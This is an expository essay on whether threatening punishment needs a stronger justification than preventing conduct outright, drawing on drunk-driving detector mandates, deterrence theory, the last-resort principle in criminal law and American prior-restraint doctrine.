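# Whether threatening punishment needs a stronger justification than preventing conduct outright

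## What counts as threatening punishment and what counts as outright prevention

A state can try to stop people from doing something in two broad ways. It can leave them able to do it and announce that it will punish anyone who does, which is how most criminal law works. Or it can make it impossible for anyone to do it, with a lock, a fence, a guard or a cell. Moral philosophers, criminal lawyers, free-speech lawyers and economists have each asked which of the two needs the stronger justification, and they have reached different answers.

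People sometimes judge prevention to be milder than punishment and sometimes more serious. Locking a door against a thief seems far milder than jailing him, since the lock only keeps him from goods he had no right to. But forbidding a newspaper article before it appears seems more serious than awarding damages over it afterwards, and American judges are especially suspicious of such bans, which they call prior restraints.

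Both pairs are slightly unfair comparisons. A householder locks her own door, while the state runs the jail. The thief wanted something the law already denied him, while the editor's article may be lawful. A fairer test would compare the state threatening to punish a forbidden act with the state preventing that same act.

A threat of punishment is an announced intention to penalize anyone who does a forbidden act, but it leaves the act possible. Outright prevention means stopping an act whatever the person decides, by force, confinement or a barrier. A barrier is a physical or technical device that makes an act impossible or much harder, such as a lock or a chip that will not run.

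### Drunk driving under three kinds of control

The United States uses, or plans to use, three legal tools against drunk driving. In 2023, 12,429 people died in crashes involving a driver at or over the usual legal limit, about 30 per cent of all road deaths in the country, according to *Advanced Impaired Driving Prevention Technology* (2026), a report to Congress by the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration.

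The oldest tool is the criminal penalty. A drunk driver can still start the car and perhaps get home, but he faces court if the police stop him. La Nación's *Oficial y confirmado* describes the case of Austin Lockwood, a 23-year-old passenger who died in a crash in 2018. The driver was impaired and was sentenced to three years in prison. Lockwood's mother now campaigns for devices that would have kept the car from moving.

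An ignition interlock is a breath-test lock fitted to the car of someone already convicted. The driver blows into it, and the engine will not start if he has been drinking.

The newest tool exists only in statute. In 2021 Congress ordered NHTSA to require every new passenger car to have technology that detects an impaired driver and then prevents or limits the car's operation. The detector must be passive, meaning it works without the driver doing anything, and MADD (2026), the campaign group Mothers Against Drunk Driving, therefore insists it is neither a breathalyser nor an interlock. The rule was due in November 2024. NHTSA told Congress in February 2026 that it had found no commercially available product that detects drunkenness both passively and accurately. The House of Representatives had just voted 268 to 164 against stripping the law's funding, according to The Independent's *Federal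 law would stop the cars of drunk or impaired drivers*. In June a House committee backed a delay, and in late October, as Blaze Media's *Kill-Switch Update* (2026) noted, the agency had still not formally proposed a rule.

The interlock and the detector do much the same thing to a car, but they differ legally. In *Should We Make Crime Impossible?*, the law professor Michael Rich (2013) uses "impossibility structure", a term the legal scholar Edward Cheng suggested to him, for a government mandate that makes a class of crime practically impossible for everyone. The detector would be one, but the convicted driver's interlock is not, because a court's earlier finding about that particular driver justifies restricting him. Rich argues that without such a finding, the state needs a different justification.

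He also distinguishes impossibility from very good policing. A camera that catches every driver who runs a red light makes the offence a bad idea, but drivers can still commit it, whereas a device that senses the light and applies the brakes makes it impossible. In his shorthand, people "shouldn't" commit an offence under ordinary criminal law and "can't" commit it under an impossibility structure. The term excludes private precautions, however effective. A homeowner who puts bars on her own windows raises no constitutional question, but a government order to bar every window in the country does.

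### Stop orders and licences

Much of what lawyers call prevention does not physically stop anyone. A stop order, such as a restraining order against a violent husband or an injunction against a newspaper, commands a named party not to do something. A licence is permission that someone must obtain before doing an otherwise forbidden act. The husband can still walk up to the house, the editor can still run the presses, and the unlicensed driver can still start the car. If anything holds them back, it is the penalty for disobedience. Stop orders and licences are therefore indirect threats of punishment.

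In the newspaper example, banning an article doesn't make it impossible to publish. So if banning the article is worse than suing over it, the reason must be the ban's timing, the official who issues it, or how little anyone yet knows about the harm.

A stop order can become a barrier. Rich imagines mobile phones that block someone under a restraining order from contacting the victim. Barriers are also usually backed by a threat of punishment. Some people will always get past the device, by skill or luck, so the act has to remain a crime if the state is to deal with them. American copyright law goes further and makes it a crime to create software that defeats copy protection.

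Prison is both a threatened punishment and a form of outright prevention. A prison sentence carries out the threat, and while it lasts, confinement keeps the prisoner from committing most crimes whether or not he has changed his mind. So the choice is usually about which method to rely on mainly and which to keep as a backup, rather than whether to use only one.

### Barriers that deter

Deterrence means discouraging an act by making it look unattractive to the person considering it. A barrier can do this, just as a penalty can. A burglar who sees a heavy lock may not bother to try it. Strategists call this deterrence by denial, as opposed to deterrence by punishment. The distinction is usually traced to *Deterrence and Defense* (Snyder, 1961), a study of nuclear-age military policy.

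Schaub (2009) explains the difference in terms of expected value. An opponent compares the expected value of defying a demand with that of complying, and a deterrent works if it makes defiance worth less. Denial lowers the expected gain from defiance, while punishment raises the expected loss. For a burglar, let *B* be the value of the haul, *p* the chance of getting it, *F* the loss the penalty would cause him and *q* the chance that he suffers it. Breaking in is then worth *pB* − *qF*. Suppose the haul is worth 1,000. A lock that cuts his chance of success from 90 per cent to 20 per cent reduces the expected value of the burglary by 700. If the chance of punishment is 5 per cent, *F* would have to rise by 14,000 to have the same effect.

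Everyday examples mix threats of punishment with outright prevention. In the book review *Traditional Deterrence, Contemporary Insecurity*, Swan writes that deterrence by denial is as simple as securing a car, and his precautions include cameras, anti-theft devices and leaving no valuables inside. The last two deny the thief something, but a camera that only records him makes his punishment more likely, so it counts as a threat of punishment.

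Rich gives a reason not to treat barriers as just another kind of deterrent. A steering lock that makes theft more trouble still appeals to the thief's reasoning, he says, whereas an impossibility structure aims only to frustrate him. It is probably better to say that one device both deters people who know about it and weigh their chances, and stops people who try anyway. Only the stopping is outright prevention, and it also works on people who were never going to weigh their chances, such as a drunk driver.

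### What has to be justified

Justifying a barrier mainly means justifying installing it and letting it run. A threat of punishment has three stages, and someone may accept one and reject another.

The state threatens punishment before it inflicts any, and announcing the threat injures nobody by itself. The sentencing scholar Andrew Ashworth writes in *The Common Sense and Complications of General Deterrent Sentencing* that when a legislature creates a crime, it declares certain conduct wrong and makes a conditional threat that anyone who engages in it will be liable to conviction and punishment up to a certain limit.

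The threat of punishment also puts pressure on people's choices, including the choices of those who never break the law. Deterrence, as Ashworth puts it, works through the mind, so a penalty cannot deter someone who has never heard of it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Moral Permissibility of Punishment* contrasts deterrence, which influences choices, with incapacitation, which restricts them by removing someone's power to offend.

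The last stage is carrying out the threat by imposing the penalty after the threat has failed to stop the act. If a legal system never did this, people would soon ignore its threats. But the crime has already happened, and the penalty falls on an actual person. Punishment is also meant to be burdensome, unlike taxes, which the state would gladly raise painlessly if it could. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Punishment* (2001) adds a second feature, condemnation, which separates punishment from mere penalties such as parking tickets. So threatening a parking fine needs less justification than threatening prison.

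The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart split the justification of punishment into separate questions: why have such a system, whom may it punish, and how much? Only the first applies to putting a detector in every car, because the detector applies to everyone and doesn't select offenders or set sentences. Applying to everyone is either its great merit or the problem with it.

The phrase "stronger justification" is also ambiguous. It can mean a weightier purpose, so that the state may use the tool only against serious harms. It can mean better proof, so that officials must be surer of their facts. Or it can mean stricter procedure, with a hearing, a judge and a right of appeal rather than a decision by a clerk or a machine.

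Before a court jails a drunk driver, it must find him guilty beyond reasonable doubt at a trial where he can answer the charge. The detector would immobilise his car on a sensor reading. Thomas Massie, the Kentucky congressman behind the attempt to strip the detector law's funding, told a story of a mother who swerves in a snowstorm to miss a neighbour's pet and whose car then shuts down because it has classed her as impaired. The dashboard, he said, could become "your judge, your jury, and your executioner". He exaggerates, but his complaint about procedure is fair. The detector's procedure takes place earlier, when the rule is written. NHTSA must set a practicable standard in objective terms, and it has received more than 3,000 public comments, but the mother in Massie's story would get no hearing on her own case.

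Proof is the weaker point for now. Americans make about 227 billion driving trips a year, and NHTSA expects that even a detector with 99.9 per cent accuracy could make millions to tens of millions of mistakes annually, stopping sober drivers or letting drunk ones through. That estimate may be low, since an error on one in every thousand trips would mean about 227 million mistakes a year, more than the 127 million annual episodes of drunk driving that the agency cites. Still, a sober driver whose car won't start usually loses an evening, far less than the years a wrongful conviction may take. One could reasonably require less proof from the detector than from a court, but also a weightier purpose, because the detector affects every driver in the country.

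### The principles behind the dispute

Necessity means that the state may impose harm only if no less harmful means would achieve the same protection. Jeremy Bentham, the founder of utilitarianism, held that all punishment is in itself an evil, admissible only so far as it "promises to exclude some greater evil". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that consequentialists, who judge a practice by its results, still reject punishment if some less burdensome means would serve the same end. This test seems to favour barriers if we consider only the offender, his family and the state. A car that will not start for a drunk driver spares him a prison term, spares his family the consequences, and saves the cost of catching and trying him. But the test must also count the burden on everyone else the barrier affects, and on NHTSA's figures only about one trip in 1,800 involves a drunk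 driver.

Proportionality requires that the harm not be excessive for the wrong or danger it answers. It can rule out a harm even when that harm is necessary. If nothing short of ten years in prison would deter a shoplifter, a ten-year sentence would meet the necessity condition but would plainly be disproportionate. A punishment is judged against the seriousness of the offence, which English sentencing guidelines assess by the harm done and the offender's culpability. A barrier goes up before anyone has offended, so it can be judged only against the danger.

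Retribution is the idea that wrongdoers deserve punishment, whether or not it prevents anything. For a retributivist, a barrier cannot replace punishment, because the person it stops has not yet done anything to deserve punishment. Even if a barrier would have been cheaper, a retributivist does not count that against a deserved punishment.

Another objection, which goes back to Immanuel Kant, is that punishing one person to deter others uses him merely as a means. Jailing a driver to frighten other drivers takes up part of his life for the sake of their safety. The usual reply is that he had fair warning and could have chosen not to drive. The objection applies less easily to a lock, which obstructs the thief without using him. The sober driver stranded by a detector is in a position closer to the taxpayer's, because the state foresees her inconvenience but would rather avoid it.

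There are four competing views on whether threatening punishment needs a stronger justification than outright prevention. The first is that it does, because threats commit the state to harming people deliberately after the damage is done, while prevention only keeps a wrong from happening. The second is that prevention needs the stronger justification, because it takes the decision away from people before anyone has shown that they would have done wrong. The third bases both on a single right of self-protection, so whatever entitles people to put up a barrier against an attack also entitles them to threaten the attacker. Economists mostly take the fourth view, that neither is morally preferable at the outset and the state should choose whichever results in less total harm, error and expense.

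## The view that threats of punishment need the stronger justification

A car lock and a prison sentence for car theft both protect the owner, but the lock works before the theft and the sentence comes after it. People who hold that threats of punishment need the stronger justification usually begin with this difference. They add that punishment uses the offender to influence other people, and that states resort to it while neglecting gentler ways to prevent crime.

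### Harm after the act

A passer-by who drags a mugger off his victim may hurt the mugger, but she stops the mugging. A court that jails him six months later hurts him more, and is too late to stop it. Jailing him can still help prevent future muggings, by keeping him off the street or by deterring him and others. It may also give him what he deserves, which is reason enough for a retributivist. The rest of the argument matters mainly to people who doubt that desert is enough.

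The legal theorist Finkelstein (1999), in *Threats and Preemptive Practices*, gives an example of how much timing matters. A woman may kill a man to stop him from raping her, yet death is too severe a punishment for rape. The wrong and the harm to the man are the same in both cases. Doubt about his guilt doesn't explain the difference, since execution would seem too severe even if nobody questioned his guilt. Finkelstein uses the example against theories that make the right to punish as broad as the right of self-defence.

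The gap shows that punishing someone is harder to justify than stopping them, at least when both do the same harm. But punishment may be failing the same test that defence passes, rather than facing a stricter one. Killing the attacker prevents a rape, while executing him afterwards comes too late to prevent it and might discourage some others, though nobody can say how many. A single rule that allows serious harm only when it provides enough protection could therefore permit the killing and forbid the execution.

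Inflicting a harm as punishment can be harder to justify than inflicting it in defence, but merely threatening it can be easier. Finkelstein points out that it is sometimes permissible to threaten a harm that it would be wrong to inflict straight away. Under the old common law, police officers and ordinary citizens could shoot a fleeing suspect in any felony if he ignored a warning to stop. The US Supreme Court later restricted this to officers with probable cause to believe that the suspect is dangerous. Finkelstein says that killing a person presumed innocent merely to keep him from running away is excessive, but she accepts that an officer may threaten to do it. She also argues that the chance of deterrence gained by the warning can sometimes justify the shot.

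### Punishing one person to discourage others

If a sentence comes too late to prevent the crime, it deters mostly by influencing other people. That raises the Kantian objection that the state uses the offender merely as a means. Finkelstein considers the argument that shooting fleeing suspects is justified because more suspects will then stop when told to. She rejects it because it would allow an officer to shoot one man just to make the next one more likely to stop. She argues that a liberal state has to justify each act of violence to the person who suffers it.

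The legal philosopher Victor Tadros has tried hardest to meet the objection without appealing to desert. In one of his examples, described in course notes from Pomona College, Fred and Evelyn have each hired a hit man to kill Wayne. Fred has a duty to stop the killing he set in motion, even by taking the bullet himself, so Wayne may pull Fred into the path of the bullet from Fred's hit man. Wayne may likewise use Evelyn to block the bullet from hers. According to the notes, this isn't yet deterrence, which harms one person to stop someone else's crime.

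*Rethinking The Ends of Harm* lays out how Tadros gets from the hit men to deterrence by extending the offender's duty. An offender who breaks his duty not to harm the victim has a duty to stop the harm from happening or, if it happens anyway, to put it right. He usually can't undo the crime, but by accepting a punishment that deters others he can make his victim safer from similar crimes. *Innocence Lost* describes the general idea that others may use someone's suffering for a good end if that person has an enforceable duty to undergo it. This makes punishment for deterrence easier to defend, but the step from repair to deterrence is a large one. A burglar surely owes his victim repairs and compensation, though it is much less obvious that he also owes her two years in prison to deter strangers.

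A simpler reply is that detention also burdens one person for other people's benefit. Hardly anyone objects to quarantining a patient with a dangerous infection, though he has done nothing wrong. Elzein (2021), in *Deterrence and Self-Defence*, thinks this makes it odd to accept locking up dangerous offenders but reject deterrence on Kantian grounds. One could say that a detainee's suffering is only a side effect of keeping people safe, whereas deterrence requires suffering. Elzein doubts that this difference settles the question, because people also accept intended harm in self-defence, such as shooting an attacker in the head.

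Her reply shows that using someone as a means isn't always wrong, but the two cases still differ. The attacker and the dangerous prisoner are themselves the source of the danger. A man jailed only as a warning may pose no further danger, in which case his sentence protects people from others rather than from him. The state needs an extra reason to jail him, such as Tadros's duty or the philosopher Warren Quinn's claim that the right to punish comes from the right to make protective threats. Detention may protect people less than it appears to, however. Elzein cites some evidence that dangerous offenders commit as many crimes inside prison as outside. If so, locking them up partly shifts the danger to other prisoners.

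### Elzein's argument from necessity

Elzein is willing to suppose that self-defence outweighs the Kantian objection. Her own complaint is that punishment for deterrence fails the ordinary conditions of self-defence. The argument goes roughly as follows:

1. If desert does not justify punishing people to deter crime, the best remaining justification is collective self-defence.
2. Self-defence fully justifies harm only as a last resort, when the defender has not neglected some fairly harmless and similarly effective way to stay safe.
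3. Deterrence is meant to prevent crimes that nobody has committed yet, so the state must compare it with other practical ways of preventing them.
4. Many fairly harmless ways exist, and present societies underuse them.
5. Punishment for deterrence is therefore not a last resort, and self-defence justifies it weakly at best.

The second step starts from the necessity condition. As The Philosophers' Magazine's *Should You Stand Your Ground* explains, a defender who can stop an attacker by breaking his arm may not kill him instead. Elzein extends this condition to precautions that the defender could have taken earlier, but not to every conceivable one. Wearing armour all day would make people safer from knives, but they don't lose the right to fight off a knife attacker if they go without it.

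She explains the third step by adapting a famous example from Robert Nozick. An innocent man is falling towards a woman at the bottom of a well and will crush her unless she disintegrates him with a ray gun. Many philosophers think she is permitted to fire. But suppose she works in that well every day, under a windy mountain path from which people constantly fall. She could put up a fence, a warning sign or a safety net, but she never does, and she disintegrates dozens of people a day. Her claim that she had no choice now sounds unconvincing.

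Elzein compares detaining a dangerous offender to firing a ray gun at someone who is already falling. The state can no longer improve the offender's childhood, so it has fewer options. Planning a deterrent is more like choosing in advance between a fence and a better ray gun, while the state still has other options. She therefore thinks confinement, a form of outright prevention, is easier to justify than deterrence.

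She says a harm is less of a last resort when the defender could easily have prevented the danger harmlessly, had a special responsibility to do so, or keeps having to injure people because of the same neglect. She thinks all three conditions apply to modern societies, which have a special duty to people whom poverty and bad schooling put at risk of offending. The neglected measures she lists include reducing poverty, preschool programmes, protecting children from abuse, removing lead from their surroundings, better town planning, counselling for young offenders and fairer policing. She draws on the philosopher Caruso, who treats crime as a public health problem and puts prevention and social justice ahead of sanctions.

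The weakest step is the fourth. Elzein cites research linking each measure to less crime, but the argument requires that some combination of measures would protect people about as well without any threat of punishment. Two of her measures, counselling for convicted teenagers and fairer policing, presuppose a criminal justice system. In *Applying Ultima Ratio*, the legal philosopher Husak makes the general point that other measures can supplement a criminal law without being a reason to repeal it. He gives the example of rape, where self-defence classes and education together with the law probably prevent more rapes than either the law or those measures would alone.

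A preschool place offered today also can't prevent this year's burglaries, because this year's burglars are already adults. Elzein lets the state set aside its past failures when it detains a dangerous man, because his childhood is over. The same reasoning applies to the people the state hopes to deter this year. She could answer that the state faces the same choice every year and keeps neglecting preschools, which is her third condition. That's a fair reply, but it supports building preschools more than it supports repealing the burglary law in the meantime.

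Elzein argues that a state that goes on punishing has an urgent duty to make better use of gentler methods, but she does not say that it loses its right to punish. She compares the state to someone who lives beside a drug-research centre and never shuts the front door. Violent but blameless research subjects keep wandering in, and the householder has to injure them. By the hundredth intruder, leaving the door open has become a serious wrong, but the householder may still fight back.

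Her argument is strongest against severe sentences. She cites evidence that deterrence depends much more on how certain punishment is than on how harsh it is. If that is right, a long sentence may fail the test of necessity even where some penalty passes it.

### When prevention burdens everyone

Most of Elzein's alternatives don't prevent crime outright. A child who attends a good preschool, for example, can still commit crimes later. So even if her argument succeeds, it doesn't show that states should replace threats with barriers. A barrier is a gentler alternative only if it is fairly harmless itself, and many barriers, like the drunk-driving detector, would have to monitor everyone to stop a few.

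Necessity depends on who suffers the harm as well as how much harm is done. In *The Limits of Self-Defense*, the philosopher McMahan describes a victim who can save herself either by breaking her attacker's arm or by doing a smaller harm to an innocent bystander. He says she should break the arm. The attacker, unlike the bystander, has made himself liable to the harm he would suffer.

On McMahan's reasoning, a state could sometimes justify jailing a few guilty people to spare millions of innocent people a smaller burden. He is discussing defence against an attack, so anyone who applies his example to punishment still has to explain why an offender remains liable after the attack is over. But the example still undermines the assumption that prevention is automatically gentler than punishment. Removing lead from old houses doesn't burden innocent people in this way, since it also makes the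 residents healthier. Elzein's argument is therefore much stronger for lead removal than for a camera in every home.

### Criminal law as a last resort

Criminal lawyers have their own version of the necessity argument, the principle that legislators should use criminal law only as a last resort, or *ultima ratio*. In *Criminalization as Last Resort (Ultima Ratio)*, the Swedish criminal lawyer Jareborg assumes that punishment is the state's most intrusive response to illegal conduct. Prison takes away a person's liberty, expresses society's severe censure, and often permanently damages family and working life. A legislature should therefore try other means first.

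Jareborg suggests an order for those other means. The state should start by not interfering. If it must interfere, it should prefer support, insurance and licensing to coercion, and any necessary coercion need not be a sanction. If the state needs sanctions, private lawsuits might be preferable to administrative penalties, and criminal punishment comes last. This order gives some support to putting barriers before punishment, since a barrier can coerce people without imposing a sanction.

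He limits the claim to prison and harsher punishments. He notes that Swedish administrative fees are often heavier than criminal fines and come with weaker procedural safeguards. Tadros warns in *Crime and the Distribution of Security* that civil regulation generally protects an accused person less than criminal law does, with a lower standard of proof and often no requirement to prove a guilty mind. Moving away from punishment can therefore make it easier for the state to penalize innocent people.

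The principle that criminal law should be a last resort is less demanding than it sounds. Jareborg concludes that in its usual form it adds nothing to the ordinary reasons for and against making something a crime, such as blame, need and cost. Tadros thinks "last resort" can only mean that no better alternative exists, which nobody would dispute. It is also hard to test whether a criminal law is necessary when its goal is as vague as reducing some conduct to an acceptable level. For murder, torture and armed robbery, Jareborg would not look for alternatives, because such acts are blameworthy enough to justify a criminal law.

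Husak argues that condemnation weakens the principle, even though being publicly branded a criminal is an extra harm that might seem to strengthen it. If one purpose of criminal law is to condemn wrongdoing, an alternative must condemn as well as prevent, and no other official procedure condemns as forcefully. A lock that made rape impossible, for example, would prevent it without condemning anyone. Husak keeps the principle but expects it to make little difference, except perhaps for offences whose purpose is wholly preventive.

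Husak tests the principle on drug possession. If the law against possession exists to condemn drug use, the principle gives no reason to repeal it. If the law exists only to prevent use, it might fail even as a supplement to other measures, because some teenagers want drugs because they are forbidden, and a criminal record can push a user back towards drugs. Husak admits that nobody knows how large these effects are.

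### Threats that work

If a threat of punishment worked perfectly, everyone would obey and nobody would suffer the harms of punishment. The objections that the state punishes too late, imposes disproportionate penalties, or uses offenders as examples apply only when it carries out the threat, whereas even a perfect barrier would get in people's way.

Real threats sometimes fail, however, and legislators know it. A state can't rely on bluffing for long, as Finkelstein argues, so a legislature that makes a threat is also deciding to punish some of the people who ignore it. Suppose a law threatens a year in prison, deters 900 of 1,000 would-be offenders, and leads to the conviction of half the rest. The legislature has prevented 900 crimes but also chosen to impose 50 years of imprisonment. It can't defend the law by pointing only to the people it deterred. In practice, the number of people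 punished can be large. In 2005, Husak put the number of drug offenders in American jails and prisons at about 460,000.

A threat can be wrong even if nobody carries it out. Finkelstein's example is a parent who threatens a child with a severe beating for refusing to go to bed. The threat is coercive and arguably unjustified even if the child obeys. But this is an objection to excessive threats, and it wouldn't count against threatening a modest fine for littering.

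The arguments from necessity and last resort apply directly to making the threat, because a legislature compares its options before anyone has offended. Sapir and Rubinstein (2024) want judges to apply the last-resort principle case by case as well, which would extend it to carrying out threats. The arguments are strongest against a long prison sentence for conduct that the state could reduce about as well by means that burden nobody much. They are weak against a small fine that most people heed, especially if the only alternative is a barrier that burdens everyone.

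## The view that outright prevention needs the stronger justification

American judges require a stronger justification for preventing speech than for threatening to punish it. A newspaper that prints a libel may have to pay damages, but the victim can rarely get a court to stop the article in advance. In *The Doctrine of Prior Restraint* (1955), the Yale law professor Thomas Emerson explained that the rule concerns how the state restricts speech, not which speech it restricts. Judges will strike down a prior restraint even on speech that the state could lawfully punish afterwards.

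Most prior restraints are licensing requirements or stop orders, so they too depend on a penalty for disobedience. The doctrine is therefore a comparison between two kinds of threat, and it applies only indirectly to locks and detectors. But several of the reasons behind it apply more strongly to a barrier, because nobody can choose to disobey one.

### How advance bans on speech became suspect

In 1526 an English church court summoned a printer, Thomas Berthelet, for printing a bishop's sermon before the bishop had approved its publication. The sermon, which supported burning heretical books, was itself unobjectionable, according to Meyerson's *The Neglected History of the Prior Restraint Doctrine*. By 1662 English printers needed a licence for everything they printed, and the law allowed only twenty master printers. Parliament let the system lapse in 1695, mainly because it had become unwieldy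 and absurd. Prosecutions for seditious libel continued and became more frequent and more severe.

The eighteenth-century jurist William Blackstone wrote that liberty of the press meant "laying no previous restraints upon publications", and that a writer who published something illegal had to take the consequences. Supporters of the Sedition Act of 1798, which made it a crime to publish false and malicious attacks on the United States government, argued that the Act left this liberty intact because it punished people only after they had published. James Madison called the distinction between prior restraint and later punishment a "mockery". The Supreme Court eventually held that the First Amendment limits later punishment as well, but judges remained especially suspicious of advance bans.

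The leading case is *Near v. Minnesota* (1931). A state law let courts forbid anyone to keep publishing a "malicious, scandalous and defamatory" newspaper. A county attorney used it against *The Saturday Press*, a Minneapolis weekly that had accused the authorities of going easy on a gangster. The Supreme Court struck down the law, five to four. The dissenters saw no real resemblance to the old licensing system. Emerson concedes that they had a point on paper, since nobody had to submit anything for approval and the publishers faced punishment only if they offended again. But a single judge could jail them without a jury for breaking a vague order, so a prudent publisher would have shown him any doubtful article first. The majority allowed for exceptions, such as a wartime ban on printing the sailing dates of troopships.

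In the Pentagon Papers case (1971), the government tried to stop newspapers from publishing a leaked Defense Department history of the Vietnam War. The Supreme Court refused to block publication, citing the heavy presumption against prior restraints. Justice Byron White, who voted with the majority, added that he would have no difficulty upholding criminal convictions on facts that would not justify an injunction, so the newspapers could still be prosecuted after publishing.

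Five years later, in *Nebraska Press Association v. Stuart*, the Court overturned an order that had kept reporters from publishing a murder suspect's confessions before his trial. Chief Justice Warren Burger drew on Alexander Bickel, who had argued the New York Times's side in the Pentagon Papers case. Bickel had said that a criminal statute chills speech, whereas a prior restraint freezes it.

### Emerson's case against the censor

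Emerson's first reason is that licensing subjects more material to official scrutiny than prosecution does. A prosecutor looks at publications that somebody has complained about or that otherwise catch his attention, while a licenser inspects everything in his field, including the large amount of material nobody would have objected to.

Prosecution after publication at least lets readers see an article and make up their own minds about it. A ban keeps the article from them altogether, or delays it through a long dispute, after which it may be stale. Emerson thinks delay is especially serious for films, whose producers have large sums at stake.

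Bans are also easier to issue than prosecutions are to win. A prosecutor has to commit time, money and staff, and may hesitate because of what a trial will do to the defendant. A censor needs only "a simple stroke of the pen", and the citizen then has to challenge the ban.

Licensing also has weaker procedural safeguards. A licensing official doesn't have to presume innocence, prove anything beyond reasonable doubt or persuade a jury. He often works out of public view, and judges who review his decisions tend to defer to his expertise. His career also depends on finding things to suppress. Prosecutors have the same incentive to some extent, as Emerson admits, but few of them concentrate on a single kind of offence or have as much power.

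Officials may also have to decide before anyone knows the facts. Mayton (1982), in *Toward a Theory of First Amendment Process*, attacks the doctrine but concedes that a judge who forbids future speech may have to guess at both its content and its effects. Mayton replies that the speech often already exists in writing, so the judge can read it. The judge must still predict its effects, however. In the Pentagon Papers case, the government predicted harm to peace talks and to soldiers in combat, and no court could check the prediction without letting the newspapers publish.

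Some publishers like licensing because it tells them what they may print without risking prison. Emerson accepts that this helps them, but objects that the public ends up with less to read and that the system makes no allowance for bolder writers who would have taken the risk.

His reasons mainly concern approval by an executive official, and he says that many of them apply less strongly to other prior restraints. He also concedes that severe punishment, ruthlessly enforced, can suppress more speech than a censor would. The doctrine is a generalization about how officials usually behave in an open society. Judges adopt it because it would be hard to compare the two systems afresh in every case.

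### Disobeying a ban

Someone who breaks a criminal law can argue at his trial that the law is unconstitutional, and if he is right he goes free. But under the collateral bar rule, a person tried for contempt after disobeying a court order usually cannot defend himself by challenging the order. The court considers only whether he did what the order forbade.

Two Supreme Court cases from the 1963 civil rights marches in Birmingham, Alabama, show how much this matters. In *Shuttlesworth v. Birmingham* (1969), the Court overturned a minister's conviction for marching without a parade permit. The permit law gave officials too much discretion, so he had been free to ignore it. But in *Walker v. Birmingham* (1967), the Court had upheld the contempt convictions of marchers who defied an injunction based on the same permit law.

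The rule explains much of what Bickel meant by freezing. A speaker who thinks a statute is void can speak and risk punishment, but one who thinks an injunction is void must keep quiet until she wins her appeal. By then the election or the strike may be over. Mayton finds the rule acceptable after a full trial, but he also worries about temporary orders, such as one that stops a political rally on the day it is scheduled.

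*Freedman v. Maryland* (1965) dealt with some of these problems for film licensing. Maryland required cinemas to submit every film to a board of censors. The Supreme Court struck down the scheme because the board could in effect keep a film off the screen without a judge's involvement. The Court still allowed film licensing, provided that the censor was responsible for going to court and a judge decided promptly after hearing both sides. Any ban in the meantime had to be as short as practicable. These safeguards address Emerson's complaints about easy bans and weak procedure fairly well. They do little about breadth, since the censors may still look at every film.

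### Whether later punishment silences more people

Mayton thinks criminal laws against speech need a stronger justification than injunctions do, the reverse of the American courts' view. He agrees that administrative censorship is dangerous. But an injunction comes from a judge, names a particular party and forbids particular speech, normally after both sides have argued. A criminal law threatens everyone who might fall within it, and cautious people stay silent without any judge deciding whether they had a right to speak.

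Mayton cites an Atlanta district attorney who repeatedly prosecuted distributors of books, magazines and films that his office considered obscene. The distributors eventually withdrew the material because they could not afford to keep defending themselves, and the district attorney dropped about forty cases in return. No court had found all of the material obscene. In *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963), a Rhode Island commission told a distributor that certain books were objectionable and that it would recommend prosecution if he kept selling them. The Supreme Court called this a prior restraint, but Mayton points out that the distributor withdrew the books because he feared later punishment.

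Suppose a vague obscenity law leads 5 per cent of 2,000 bookshops to drop a lawful novel. The book disappears from 100 shops, though no judge has read it. An injunction against a single shop would remove it only from that shop. Meyerson replies that such comparisons can't settle the argument, because nobody can measure whether a weak threat to many people suppresses more speech than a strong threat to a few. He would rather oppose both, and he defends the doctrine as a second line of protection wherever the state may punish some speech.

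Mayton is persuasive when the choice is between a vague criminal law and a narrow injunction issued after a full hearing. But a legislature that lets courts issue injunctions needn't repeal its criminal laws. If it keeps both, booksellers still censor themselves, and the bolder ones who would have risked prosecution now face a ban as well. In the Pentagon Papers case, the New York Times announced that it would not abide by an ambiguous espionage statute but would obey an injunction. Mayton cites this as evidence that injunctions deter effectively. It also supports Bickel, because a newspaper willing to defy the threat of punishment would have obeyed an order not to publish.

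Another criticism concerns the victims of speech. Bendor (1999), in *Prior Restraint, Incommensurability, and the Constitutionalism of Means*, argues that no later penalty can restore a person's lost privacy or reputation, or a nation's lost security. If the state may act only afterwards, the public enjoys the benefits of free publication while a few individuals bear the losses. Bendor concludes that the only serious constitutional obstacle to prior restraints is that they delay lawful speech. His argument is strongest where one disclosure does all the damage, and weaker where a ban wouldn't keep the secret. In 1979, for example, a federal court stopped the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article on how to make a hydrogen bomb, but the government gave up the attempt after other publishers obtained the material.

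### Filters on the internet

An internet filter can prevent speech in a way that no injunction can. Rich imagines a government order to filter all internet traffic for child pornography. Nobody has a constitutional right to send such material, but a filter that made mistakes would also block lawful speech. Courts usually tolerate a law that covers a little protected speech, because they can exempt the speaker when a case arises. With a filter, a case may never arise, because the speech never appears. Rich therefore calls such barriers "true prior restraints".

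The Birmingham marchers could at least march and argue about it later, whereas someone whose message a filter blocks has no way to disobey. The filter also has the breadth Emerson described, because it checks every message, and it can block them even more easily than a censor with a pen. *Freedman* suggests a partial remedy, which is to make the government quickly justify its blocking to a judge. But courts could not hold a hearing for each of millions of messages, so they could realistically review only the filter's rules and a selection of its errors.

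Moderators often remove material after it has appeared, which looks more like later punishment. But Rich notes that Jonathan Zittrain, a scholar of internet law, compared the removal of copyright-infringing material after publication to a prior restraint. The comparison makes sense if the removal is quick and complete, since later readers are in much the same position as if the material had been banned in advance. It makes less sense if thousands of people have already read it. The constitutional doctrine restrains only the government, so a company that deletes posts under its own rules may judge them poorly without imposing a prior restraint in the legal sense. That changes if officials have ordered or pressured it to act, as the Rhode Island commission pressured the book distributor.

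### Ordinary crimes, medicines and aircraft

Outside free-speech law, judges have traditionally been somewhat reluctant to forbid crimes by injunction. Bendor mentions the old rule that a court will not issue an injunction where criminal prosecution would be an adequate remedy. One reason is that an injunction could send an accused person to a contempt hearing before a judge instead of a jury trial. This is less of a worry now, because American courts have extended jury trial and proof beyond reasonable doubt to serious criminal contempts. The rule also applies only if prosecution is adequate, so it is hardly a general preference for punishment.

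Legislatures have been much less reluctant to require approval in advance. American companies may not market a new medicine until the Food and Drug Administration approves it, and airlines may not carry passengers in an aircraft until its design is officially certified. Few people see either requirement as similar to censorship. Prosecuting a manufacturer cannot help passengers who have already died, and tests can reveal a good deal about a drug or a wing before anyone relies on it. Officials can predict the effects of a newspaper article much less reliably.

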